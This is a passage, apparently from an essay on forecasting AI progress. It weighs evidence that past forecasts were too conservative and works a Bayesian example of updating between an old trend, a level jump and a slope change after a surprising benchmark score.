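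The evidence that forecasts run too low is a little weaker than it looks. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI company leaders were also somewhat too optimistic. Todd estimates that things they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Many of the forecasts that were too low concerned programming and mathematics over the same 18 months, so they are partly the same mistake counted several times.

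Still, forecasters did make a mistake. Most of those who were late had been slow to accept a faster trend that one model after another supported, rather than having dismissed a single strange result. Forecasters should use the faster trend as the baseline and give further acceleration a higher prior, as Todd now thinks the earlier forecasts should have done.

Suppose a forecaster with this record in mind starts the example with 60% on the old trend, 10% on a level jump and 30% on a slope change. The same surprising score lowers the old trend to 5% and raises a jump to 24% and a slope change to 71%. The forecaster has good reason to expect faster progress, but the three-to-one preference for a new slope over a jump comes entirely from the prior, because the score was equally likely under both.
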